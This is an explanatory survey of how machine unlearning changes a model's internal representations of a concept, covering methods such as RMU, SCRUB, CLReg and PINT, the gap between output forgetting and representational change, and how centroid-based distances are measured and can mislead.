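# Measuring whether unlearning changes how a model represents a concept

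## Concept unlearning and what happens inside the model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early work concerned individual records. European data protection law lets people ask for their data to be deleted, and a company that trained a model on that data may then have to remove the data's influence from the model. Concept unlearning has a broader target, such as a category of image, a body of knowledge or an artistic style. The model's other abilities should stay the same.

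The forget set holds the examples that carry the concept, and the retain set holds those on which the model should not change. Researchers then compare up to three models: the original model, the unlearned model, and a retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model is the obvious standard because the forget set had no influence on it. But retraining is expensive and, for large language models, usually infeasible, as Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) point out in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*.

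Most evaluations measure only a model's output. A model shows output forgetting when a concept disappears from its predictions or text. For example, a classifier that used to recognise airplanes may now get every airplane wrong, or a language model may answer questions about viruses no better than chance. The model's internal state may or may not have changed too.

### Representations, heads and concepts

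A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which is the input's representation at that layer. One picture therefore has as many representations as the network has layers. In ResNet-18, a small image classifier common in this literature, the last representation before the output is a list of 512 numbers.

Language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one vector per token at every layer, so a researcher has to choose how to represent the whole text as a single vector. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) define a text's representation as the average of its token vectors. Atil and colleagues used the last token's vector instead, because classifiers trained on it detected toxic language better than classifiers trained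 on averages.

The head of a classifier is the part that turns the final representation into a prediction. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, define it as the last few layers, typically one to three linear ones, and call everything before it the encoder. The classifier is then $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where the encoder $h$ computes the representation of input $x$ and $g$ is the head. In the simplest case, $g$ is a single matrix with one row per class. Multiplying a row by the representation gives that class's score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

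In an image classifier, the concept is nearly always a class, because the labels already mark out the forget set. But it can be narrower than a class. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) removed rockets from a model that had been trained on them only under the broader label "vehicles".

Unlearning a concept such as "biosecurity" requires a forget set to represent it, for example a collection of research papers, because a language model has no single entry for the concept that could be deleted. The result depends a good deal on how well the forget set represents the concept. The concept may also be a behavior, such as using toxic language, and Atil and colleagues argue that this is a different problem from removing knowledge. In their experiments, a loss designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by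 only 2–3%, while one they designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

In an image generator, the concept is typically a style or a kind of object that a prompt can name. A person or a classifier has to judge whether the concept still appears in the generated pictures. Diffusion models, the usual kind of generator, build a picture from noise over many steps and compute new activations at each step, so a researcher must choose which step to examine as well as which layer.

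### How unlearning methods act

Gradient ascent is the crudest unlearning method. It does the opposite of ordinary training, adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set.

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) describes random relabelling, a method for removing a class by giving each of its examples a randomly chosen wrong label and then training the network a little longer, in the ordinary way, on the altered data.

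*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCRUB, a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to copy another's outputs. The "teacher" is a frozen copy of the original model. Training pulls the new model's output probabilities towards the teacher's on retain examples and pushes them away on forget examples. It also applies the usual classification loss to the retain set. Because the two aims interfere with each other, SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set and the retain set.

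Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), the method of Foster and colleagues, requires no further training. It scores each weight's importance to the forget set and to the full training data using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's fit is to changes in that weight. If a weight's forget-set score is more than a chosen multiple of its full-data score, SSD shrinks the weight, and the larger the ratio, the more it shrinks. With a multiple of 10 and a strength setting of 1, a weight 20 times as important to the forget set as to the full data falls to a twentieth of its value, while a weight 8 times as important stays the same.

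None of these procedures includes a term that specifies where a forget example's representation should end up. Most of them can change weights anywhere in the network, so representations may move, but only as a by-product.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is different. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with negative preference optimisation, a method that works on the probabilities a language model gives to forget texts. RMU works on the hidden activations themselves. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also supplied a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its loss, at one chosen layer, has two parts:

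$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_R) - h_{\text{old}}(x_R) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_F$ is a forget text, $x_R$ is a retain text, $h_{\text{new}}$ is the representation in the model being trained, and $h_{\text{old}}$ is the representation in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector drawn once before training, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,u$. The first term is small when the representations of forget texts are close to $c\,u$. The second term is small when the representations of retain texts are close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

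A small example shows the balance between forgetting and retaining. Let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 5$, so the target is $(3, 4)$. A forget text at $(1, 0)$ contributes $2^2 + 4^2 = 20$ to the loss. A retain text that has drifted from $(0, 2)$ to $(0.1, 2)$ has a squared shift of only 0.01, but at $\alpha = 1200$ it contributes 12. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports using $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with $c = 6.5$ and a target at layer 7. For the larger Yi-34B, it reports $\alpha = 350$, $c = 300$ and layer 15.

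On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But accuracy on the virology part of that test fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so the model also lost harmless knowledge related to the target.

Dang and colleagues give a plausible account of why pushing activations in a random direction has this effect. If every forget token has roughly the same activation vector, the later layers get almost the same input whatever the text was about. The scores for the next word then stop depending on the text, and the model produces wrong or nonsensical answers with low confidence. The derivation assumes that the activations of forget tokens equal $c\,u$ plus a little random noise, and Dang and colleagues concede that the later layers are too nonlinear for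 a complete analysis. They also found in experiments that where the forget activations are already longer than $c$, as tends to happen in middle and late layers, the forget loss fails to converge and RMU works poorly. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, ties the length of the target to the length of the original activation.

The direction appears to matter very little. An earlier version of the method steered activations from "expert" towards "novice" on topics such as bioterrorism. Its developers later found that the effect came from lengthening the activations, so they replaced the meaningful direction with a random one, without reducing performance. Because the RMU loss directly rewards a large shift of forget activations at the target layer, finding one confirms that the optimisation worked but is little evidence about whether the knowledge is gone from the weights.

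### Why outputs cannot settle the matter

Suppose a classifier has three classes (airplane, bird and car) and represents each input as two numbers. Its head has the row $(2, 0)$ for airplane, $(0, 2)$ for bird and $(-1, -1)$ for car. Each row also has a bias, a constant added to the score, which starts at zero. We then "unlearn" airplanes by changing only the airplane row, setting its weights to zero and its bias to −20.

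| Input | Representation, before and after | Scores before (airplane, bird, car) | Scores after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane 1 | (3, 1) | 6, 2, −4 | −20, 2, −4 | airplane → bird |
| Airplane 2 | (4, 1) | 8, 2, −5 | −20, 2, −5 | airplane → bird |
| Bird | (1, 3) | 2, 6, −4 | −20, 6, −4 | bird → bird |
| Car | (−2, −2) | −4, −4, 4 | −20, −4, 4 | car → car |

Accuracy drops from 100% to zero on the forget set and stays at 100% on the retain set, which is perfect unlearning by the usual output measures. The second column is the same before and after the edit, because the network computes it before reaching the edited part. Airplanes still have their own region, away from birds and cars, and putting the old row back restores the original model.

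Jeon and colleagues built a full-sized version of this trick to check how well standard tests measure unlearning. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, froze the encoder so that its weights stayed identical to the original's, and trained only the head, a single linear layer. They trained the head to copy the original model's scores, with the forget class's score set to minus infinity. This "head distillation" took 6.2 seconds, while the five published methods they compared it with took about 30 to 60 times as long. Like those methods, it got every forget image wrong, and its test accuracy was comparable. It also came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in the training data, and second closest on a direct comparison of output probabilities.

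Head distillation got top scores on a set of output tests that the field takes seriously, even though it removed nothing from the encoder. It is deliberately a sham, but the same experiments found a similar gap between outputs and features with random relabelling and one other published method, which left features that looked much like the original model's.

The head edit changes the outputs but not the representations. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that the reverse is also possible. They start from a strict version of output forgetting, in which the unlearned model's outputs must match a retrained model's on both the forget set and the retain set. Their Theorem 1 states that an unlearned model can give exactly the same output as a retrained model on every training example while its representations are distributed differently on the forget set, the retain set or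 both.

To prove this, let the head be a matrix $W$, and suppose $W z_0 = 0$ for some nonzero vector $z_0$. Add $z_0$ to the retrained model's representations of the forget examples only. Each forget example's representation moves from $h$ to $h + z_0$, but its output is unchanged because $W(h + z_0) = Wh + Wz_0 = Wh$. In the toy classifier, this would mean giving each representation a third number that all three rows of $W$ multiply by zero. Adding 7 to that number for every airplane would not change any scores.

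There are many such vectors. A ResNet-18 represents a CIFAR-10 image as 512 numbers, which its head turns into ten scores, so at least 502 independent directions in the representation have no effect on the prediction. Yong and colleagues show in a follow-up proposition that a simple linear function of the representation can still detect the shift.

The theorem is modest, as the paper acknowledges. The proof constructs a model with matching outputs but different representations, and does not show that gradient ascent or SCRUB produces one. Much of the evaluation literature infers matching representations from matching outputs without comment, and the theorem shows that this inference is invalid. Measurements are needed to find out how often real methods leave such a mismatch.

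Yong and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure the effect of unlearning. Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows how much it has changed, while comparing it with models retrained without the data shows whether it has changed as it would have if the data had been left out. On the first comparison, the edited toy head scores zero and RMU scores high by design, but neither score shows whether the concept can still be recovered. Researchers often test that by training a fresh classifier on the frozen activations. The second comparison has to allow for differences between retrained models, because training is partly random. Yong and colleagues therefore trained ten of them and tested whether an unlearned model fell outside their normal range.

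The purpose of the unlearning also matters. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that forgetting means different things in different applications, and that someone who only wants to stop a model giving outdated answers may not care what traces remain. The head edit might be enough for that person, but it would be useless to a developer who is about to publish the weights of a model with hazardous knowledge. A distance or score computed from representations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed, what it was compared with, and what conclusions about the concept that comparison supports.

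## What separating a concept could mean

Researchers who look inside unlearned models disagree about where a forgotten concept's representations should end up. Some count unlearning as a success when these representations lie far from everything else, while others want them to blend in with the representations of retained data. Both groups talk about separation, so they can draw opposite conclusions from the same plot.

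### Pushing the concept away

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, introduced CLReg, a loss term added to an ordinary unlearning method for language models. It pushes the representations of forget texts away from those of retain texts. Tang and Khanna define the forget concept as the subspace that the forget representations span, meaning every vector that one can build by scaling and adding them. They define separation as the distance between the distributions of forget and retain representations, without using this subspace. Any distance qualifies if it is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. A large distance means high separation and low entanglement.

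CLReg pairs each forget text with a paraphrase. The loss falls as the forget text's representation becomes more similar to the paraphrase's than to those of retain texts, measured by cosine similarity. Suppose a forget text is at $a = (1, 0)$, its paraphrase at $p = (0.8, 0.6)$ and a retain text at $n = (0.6, -0.8)$. A training step moves $a$ by a small multiple of $p - n = (0.2, 1.4)$. With a multiple of 0.1, the forget text moves to $(1.02, 0.14)$, and its dot product with the retain text drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

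Proposition 3.3 of the paper proves this drop for a single step with one retain text, assuming that only the forget text's representation moves. In real training, every representation moves when the weights change. With several retain texts, the result also needs a further condition, which held in 94% of the updates that Tang and Khanna logged.

Proposition 3.5 is the stronger claim that the step increases separation. It relies on the assumption that the distance between the two distributions depends only on the average dissimilarity between forget and retain vectors, which conflicts with the definition of separation. For example, if a group has half its members at $(1, 0)$ and half at $(-1, 0)$, two members drawn at random have an average cosine of 0. The average cosine is also 0 between a group entirely at $(1, 0)$ and another entirely at $(0, 1)$. A proper distance must be zero between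 the first group and itself and positive between the other two groups, so it cannot be a function of the average cosine alone. Tang and Khanna offer the propositions only as motivation and use experiments to support their case.

One of these used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding CLReg to SimNPO, a method that lowers the probability of the forget answers, reduced the entanglement score from 20.2 to 5.9. This score divides the spread within the forget and retain groups by the distance between them. In a two-dimensional UMAP plot, the retain points stayed between about −10 and 10, while the forget points reached as far as −30 and 40.

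Tang and Khanna count this picture as a success. They suggest that future work could clip the outlying forget features to complete the unlearning, which assumes the features are still there. They state that CLReg does not remove knowledge on its own but makes another method's removal more effective.

### Holding concepts apart before removal

Another argument for separation is that an unlearning method should do less damage when it removes a concept that shares little structure with the rest of what the model knows. Separation is useful here before the concept is removed, so measuring it afterwards doesn't test this argument.

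Tang and Khanna tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by splitting training into two stages. The first stage used CLReg and a loss that preserved performance on the retain data, with no forgetting loss. The second used an ordinary unlearning method without CLReg. They compared this with running the unlearning method alone, with both approaches taking 15 passes over the data in total. Adding the CLReg stage raised the combined score for forgetting and usefulness from 0.734 to 0.771 for SimNPO and from 0.654 to 0.704 for negative preference optimisation.

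These gains are modest evidence for the argument. However, the first stage also cut extraction strength, a measure of how readily the model reproduces the text it is meant to forget, from 0.890 to 0.434. Some forgetting had therefore happened before the second stage began, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from the new geometry and how much from this earlier forgetting.

### Removing what the representation predicts

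A language model predicts the next token from its representation of the text so far. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) argue that unlearning should break this link. Their method, PINT, trains the model until its final-layer representations of forget texts are statistically independent of the tokens that follow. A second loss term keeps the representations of retain texts close to their original values.

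PINT measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For $m$ positions in the forget texts, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is near 1 when the representations at positions $i$ and $j$ are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. The entry $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the same token follows both positions and 0 otherwise. The matrix $H$ subtracts the averages. The score is high when positions with the same next token have similar representations.

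Suppose the next tokens at four positions are A, A, B and B, and $p$ and $q$ are two points so far apart that their entry in $K$ is zero.

| Representations at the four positions | Next tokens | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| $p, p, q, q$ | A, A, B, B | 0.25 |
| $p, q, p, q$ | A, A, B, B | 0 |
| $p, p, p, p$ | A, A, B, B | 0 |

In the top row, a representation's location predicts the next token. The middle row still has two distinct clusters, but each contains one A and one B, so knowing the cluster does not help predict it. In the bottom row, all the representations have collapsed to a point.

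RMU pulls forget activations towards one fixed vector, so it is meant to produce the bottom row. Shkabrii and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.3 that HSIC is at most a constant times RMU's forget loss when both apply to the same layer. The constant depends on the kernel (the function that fills in $K$), the number of dimensions and the frequency of the most common token. A small RMU loss therefore guarantees a small HSIC. The reverse does not hold, because HSIC is zero in the middle row but the points are too far apart to all lie near RMU's target.

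Their Theorem 3.2 connects independence to what the model can reproduce. Exact memorisation is the fraction of forget tokens that the model predicts correctly. Some of these are lucky guesses of common words like "was", so the theorem subtracts a baseline for guessing, about 0.01 on TOFU. What remains is at most $C\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$, where $C$ measures how complicated the predictions are as a function of the representation. The bound is useful only if $C$ does not grow as HSIC shrinks. In the experiments, $C$ never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC.

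The difference between independence and collapse matters most when the forget and retain sets are closely related. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. Each attribute had eight options, so guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on occupations close to guessing. But accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, even after tuning, while PINT kept it at 97%. PINT removed one concept without harming a closely related one, which moving everything about these people to a distant region would not have achieved.

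HSIC compares forget texts only with one another. With a Gaussian kernel, it depends only on the differences between their representations, so adding the same vector to every representation doesn't change the score. The score would therefore be the same whether the whole forget set was close to the retain set or far from it.

### Blending in with the retained data

Work on image classifiers often treats a visible forget cluster as a sign of failure. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) introduced DAMP, which edits a classifier's weights directly. DAMP finds the part of the forget class's mean representation that no combination of the retained classes' means can reproduce, and makes the next layer less sensitive to it.

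They evaluate the result with a score called selectivity, computed at each layer. It is the drop in a linear classifier's ability to tell forget inputs from retain inputs, minus any loss of accuracy in telling the retained classes apart. For instance, if the forget-versus-retain score (the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is guessing) falls from 98% to 80%, and accuracy on the retained classes falls from 90% to 87%, selectivity is 18 − 3 = 15 percentage points. Pushing the forget class further away, as CLReg does, can only lower the first term.

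Selectivity can rise whether the forget class merges with one retained class or disperses among many. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, use a stricter standard, the arrangement that retraining without the forget class would produce. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and plotted its representations of test images with t-SNE, another method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The original model had a distinct cluster for each class, but in the retrained model the automobiles merged with the trucks. On CIFAR-100, a model retrained without beavers mixed them with shrews.

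The automobile cluster stayed fairly distinct after l1-sparse unlearning, which prunes weights, and after SalUn, which changes only the weights that most affect the forget-set loss. A method called L2UL scattered the automobiles across the plot. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set and SCAR, a distillation method, moved some of them towards neighbouring classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues judge that all of these methods failed to match retraining, although someone who only wanted the cluster to disappear might be content with L2UL's scattering.

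The plots alone are weak evidence, because t-SNE does not faithfully preserve large-scale distances, but the paper also reports the models' outputs. The retrained model mostly labelled automobiles as trucks. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained without each of the ten classes in turn, predictions for images of the missing class again concentrated on a few similar classes.

They also built a test around the nearest retained class. For automobiles, they took a model's "truck" score for each test image and trained a simple classifier on that one number to tell trucks from other retained images. They then measured the percentage of automobiles that the classifier accepted as trucks. The table shows this percentage for three removed classes.

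| Removed class and nearest neighbour | Retrained | Fine-tuning | SCAR | SCRUB | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8, digit 3 (MNIST) | 75 | 59 | 44 | 8 | 7 |
| Automobile, truck (CIFAR-10) | 90 | 77 | 56 | 10 | 7 |
| Beaver, shrew (CIFAR-100) | 75 | 57 | 45 | 8 | 7 |

The gap between retraining and SCRUB or SalUn is far too large to be a plotting artifact. It also appeared in the average over all ten CIFAR-10 classes and with a different network. This is good evidence that a retrained classifier treats a missing class much like its nearest neighbour, and that many unlearned classifiers do not.

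A high percentage of automobiles classified as trucks is weaker evidence that the representations merge. The truck score depends on one of 512 directions, so automobiles and trucks could get the same score and still form separate clusters along the others. A low percentage is also ambiguous, because SalUn, as Hatami and colleagues ran it, uses random relabelling, which steers most automobiles away from "truck" whatever happens to their representations.

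Hatami and colleagues provide some evidence from inside the model that does not depend on a two-dimensional plot. They measured how much the deep-layer representations of different images differed, then subtracted the same measurements for a retrained model. For a five-layer network that had unlearned frogs, most methods either left more frog structure than retraining did or distorted the retained classes. This supports the claim that retraining weakens a missing class's own structure. But the published comparison covers only one small network and one class, and does not show that frogs merged with any particular neighbouring class.

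Merging with a single neighbour may also be specific to classes that look alike, such as automobiles and trucks. A class with several near neighbours can spread over all of them. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues unlearned willow trees in a CIFAR-100 model, the model classified 25% of the willow images as palm trees, 17% as forests and 14% as oaks.

### One picture, opposite verdicts

Suppose a plot accurately shows that an unlearned model represents the forget inputs in a tight cluster, far from everything else. Whether the unlearning succeeded depends on what it was meant to achieve.

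| Target | Where it comes from | Verdict on the tight, isolated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Forget representations far from retain ones | Tang and Khanna | Success |
| Concepts held apart so that one can be removed | Tang and Khanna | A good starting point, with the removal still to do |
| Forget class hard to tell from retained classes | Hatami and colleagues | Failure |
| The arrangement that retraining gives | Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | Failure, if retraining merges the class |
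| Representations independent of the next token | Shkabrii and colleagues | Open, because it depends on the arrangement inside the cluster |

The disagreement arises partly because CLReg's evidence comes from language models and sets of texts, while the evidence for merging comes from image classifiers with one class removed. But the disagreement is also substantive. Tang and Khanna explicitly reject the belief that an unlearned model's representations must stay close to a retrained model's, although they still use the retrained model as the standard for outputs.

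Whether separating a concept is a problem can depend on the purpose of unlearning. For someone who asked a company to delete their data, an isolated cluster is a problem in itself, because anyone with access to the activations could see which inputs the company had tried to remove.

### From "apart" to "gone"

It is tempting to read an isolated cluster as proof that the model has lost the concept. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

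1. After unlearning, the forget and retain representations lie far apart relative to their spread.
2. They were closer together before, so unlearning caused the gap.
3. The model can use the concept only while the forget representations stay near the retain ones.
4. The move destroyed the information that the forget representations carried, so that no later layer or newly trained classifier could recover it.

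Measurements on the original and unlearned models can establish the gap and its cause. But the argument depends mainly on the claims about use and lost information, and measuring the distance between the two groups doesn't test either claim.

The earlier toy classifier shows why. In one version, its head ignores a third number in each representation. Setting that number to 50 for airplanes and to 0 for the bird and the car adds the same "flag" vector, $(0, 0, 50)$, to the representation of every forget input.

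The distance between the centre of the airplanes and the centre of the other two inputs grows from about 4 to about 50, while the airplanes are still only 1 apart. The plot would show a tight cluster far from everything else. Yet the model still recognises every airplane and, if anything, has gained a reliable marker for them.

Adding the flag would partly lower CLReg's loss. It reduces the cosine between the first airplane and the bird from 0.60 to 0.04 and makes the two airplanes almost identical in direction. In Tang and Khanna's two-stage experiment, CLReg did more than add a flag, since the first stage alone halved extraction strength, a measure of the model's ability to reproduce the text. That drop is the evidence of forgetting, since the distance could have grown without it.

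The flag would not change HSIC, which is unaffected by a shift shared by all forget inputs. Selectivity would fall, because a linear classifier could now pick out every airplane. But selectivity would also fall if a model had lost the concept and then gained a flag, so low selectivity does not show that the concept survives.

If all of a network's representations at a layer collapse to one point, that layer loses the concept along with everything else. Yet entanglement is at its maximum by Tang and Khanna's definition, because no distance separates the forget inputs from the retain inputs. HSIC is zero, which is correct for the forget set but does not show the damage to the rest. Selectivity does show this damage, because it also accounts for accuracy on the retained classes. With the earlier starting values and nine retained classes, the forget-versus-retain score falls by 48 points to 50%,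 but accuracy on the retained classes falls by about 79 points to 11%, so selectivity is about −31.

In Hatami and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forget class from 38% to zero and on the retained classes from about 60% to under 4%. Any measure of forgetting therefore also needs a check on the retained data, although these accuracies describe the model's outputs and do not prove that its representations collapsed.

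A class the model never saw can be used to test the opposite inference, that a model still knows a class if it still separates it from others. A network trained on animals and ships has learned to detect edges, colours and textures, so it may well put trucks in a region of their own simply because they look different, although it has never learned anything about trucks as a class. A forget cluster could be isolated for the same reason.

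Hatami and colleagues included this comparison in their evaluation of DAMP. After making the network unlearn frogs, they plotted its representations of frogs, four retained classes and trucks, which served as a novel class. They argue that an unlearned network should represent the forget class and the novel class similarly, because it should lack high-level knowledge of both. They do not expect the representations to be identical, because the network learned low-level features from frog images during its original training, whereas trucks may contain patterns that were not in its training data.

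This gives the comparison a practical advantage, since it needs no retrained model, but leaves the target vague. Nobody has said how much difference between frogs and trucks is acceptable because of leftover low-level features. The choice of novel class also matters, because some classes are closer to the retained data than others. In the nearest-neighbour test, a retrained model that had been trained on neither automobiles nor beavers classified 90% of the automobiles as trucks but only 75% of the beavers as shrews. Hatami and colleagues made the comparison only in a t-SNE plot, which they describe as a qualitative check. A stronger version would use several novel classes, measure how far each lies from the retained data, and check whether the forget class falls within their range.

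## Distances between centroids

The centroid of a group of inputs is the average of their representations at one layer. For $n$ inputs with representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it is

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The distance between two centroids is the simplest measure of whether unlearning has moved a concept. In the toy classifier from earlier, the two airplanes at $(3, 1)$ and $(4, 1)$ have their centroid at $(3.5, 1)$. The bird at $(1, 3)$ and the car at $(-2, -2)$ have theirs at $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the centroids is $\sqrt{4^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 4.0$. The cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, is about 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 2. Cosine distance depends only on direction, so centroids at $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ have a cosine distance of 0 but a Euclidean distance of 5.

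The retain centroid in this example lies where there are no bird or car representations. When the retain set contains distinct classes, it is usually better to compute a centroid for each class.

### Distance relative to spread

Multiplying every activation in the toy example by 10 increases the Euclidean distance from 4 to 40 but doesn't change how much the groups overlap. A network's behaviour can stay the same if one layer's outputs grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to a tenth. Unlearning can also change the scale of activations, and RMU does so deliberately by moving them to a scaled vector.

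Dividing the distance by the spread within the groups solves this problem. Let $D$ be the distance between the centroids, and suppose the two groups are the same size and normally distributed along the line joining the centroids, with the same standard deviation $s$. The best threshold on that line is then halfway between the centroids. It misclassifies a fraction $\Phi(-D/(2s))$ of the points, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the centroids are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, the error is about 2%. If the standard deviation is 5 instead, the error is about 42%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

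However, the best cut need not be at right angles to the line between the centroids. Suppose the representations have two coordinates that vary independently within each group, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5, and the centroids differ by $(2, 2)$. The centroids are then 2.8 apart, and the standard deviation along the line between them is about 3.6, so a cut at right angles to that line has an error of about 34%. A cut on the second coordinate alone has an error of about 2%.

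The Mahalanobis distance takes account of this by measuring each direction relative to the spread in that direction:

$$D_M = \sqrt{(c_F - c_R)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(c_F - c_R)}$$

Here $c_F$ and $c_R$ are the forget and retain centroids, and $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the example, $D_M = \sqrt{(2/5)^2 + (2/0.5)^2} \approx 4.0$. Under the same assumptions, the best linear cut has an error rate of $\Phi(-D_M/2)$, or about 2%.

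The difficulty is estimating $\Sigma$. With 200 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because the data don't vary at all in most directions. Researchers have to reduce the number of dimensions or adjust the estimate, and the result depends on how they do it.

### Chance distances and shared centroids

Two groups can have distant centroids even when there is no real difference between them. Suppose we draw two groups of 100 points from the same distribution in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. Averaging 100 points reduces the variance of each coordinate to 0.01, so the difference between two centroids has a variance of 0.02 per coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, the expected squared distance is

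$$\frac{2d}{n} = \frac{2 \times 4096}{100} \approx 82$$

and the centroids are about 9 apart by chance.

Dividing by the spread does not help here, because the spread along the line joining the centroids is still about 1. The two samples appear to be 9 standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them would separate them almost perfectly, but it would do no better than chance on new points from the same distribution. A researcher should therefore compute the centroids on one part of the data and test the separation on another.

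Another check is to shuffle the forget and retain labels many times and recompute the distance each time. If the real distance is within the range of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence of a difference. The labels should be shuffled by author rather than by question, because forty questions about two authors are not forty independent samples of "forgotten knowledge".

Centroid distance can also miss a real difference between groups. Four points at $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$ have the same centroid as four points at $(\pm 5, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 5)$. The Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances between the centroids are both zero, but vector length separates the groups perfectly. A classifier based on class means would miss this difference. A centroid distance of zero therefore doesn't show that a concept has become indistinguishable from the retained data.

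### Which centroids to compare

"Centroid distance" can refer to several comparisons with different uses. One is the distance between the centroids of forget and retain inputs within a single model. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports such distances for an image classifier before and after it unlearned airplanes. The airplane centroid moved away from most retained classes, by 3.81 units on average (standard deviation 2.59). Its distance from ships grew by 24.2%, from automobiles and trucks by 9–11%, and from animals mostly by smaller amounts.

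The paper treats these uneven changes in distance as consistent with the removal of airplane features. Rescaling alone can't explain them, but the distances don't show how well separated the classes are unless we also know the spread of each class. The distances also suggest a different outcome from the one Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found with retraining, where a missing class tended to merge with a similar one.

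The mean shift vector compares the same inputs in the original and unlearned models by subtracting the old centroid from the new one. If the model has not changed, the shift is exactly zero, so the chance distance calculated above does not apply. But almost any further training moves representations, so the shift of the forget inputs needs a comparison with the shift of the retain inputs. If the forget centroid moves by $(3, 4)$ and the retain centroid by $(3, 3.5)$, most of the movement is unrelated to the forgotten concept. The gap between the centroids changes only by the difference between the two shifts, $(0, 0.5)$.

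Individual movements can also cancel out. If one forget input moves by $(1, 0)$ and another by $(-1, 0)$, the mean shift is zero although both have moved by 1. The average pairwise distance avoids this problem because it is the mean of the distances that the inputs move.

The cosine between two models' mean shifts measures how similar the shifts are in direction, regardless of their length. If one unlearning method shifts the forget centroid by $(3, 4)$ and another by $(4, -3)$, both shifts have length 5, but their cosine is 0. A shift of $(6, 8)$ has a cosine of 1 with the first, though it is twice as long. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 from zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 would suggest a shared direction if all dimensions had similar variance. The same calculation can compare an unlearned model's shift with a retrained model's.

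### When a few dimensions dominate

In language models, dimensions do not have similar variance. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which all have 768 dimensions per layer. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension contributed at least 99% of the average similarity. In the final layer, that dimension had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

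A large coordinate that two vectors share moves their cosine similarity toward 1 but doesn't change their Euclidean distance. The vectors $(180, 1, 0)$ and $(180, 0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99997, which drops to 0 without the first coordinate. Their Euclidean distance is 1.4 either way, because the 180s cancel out. But if one of the 180s becomes 190, the Euclidean distance rises to 10.1, and the first coordinate accounts for 98% of its square.

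The large dimensions in these models did vary. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from XLNet's final layer, the remaining dimensions explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosine similarities. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the probabilities of the next word.

Their main remedy is standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. After this step, similarities between words agreed better with human judgments in nearly all layers. For unlearning, it makes sense to use the same means and standard deviations for both models, because standardising each separately would erase some of the change being measured.

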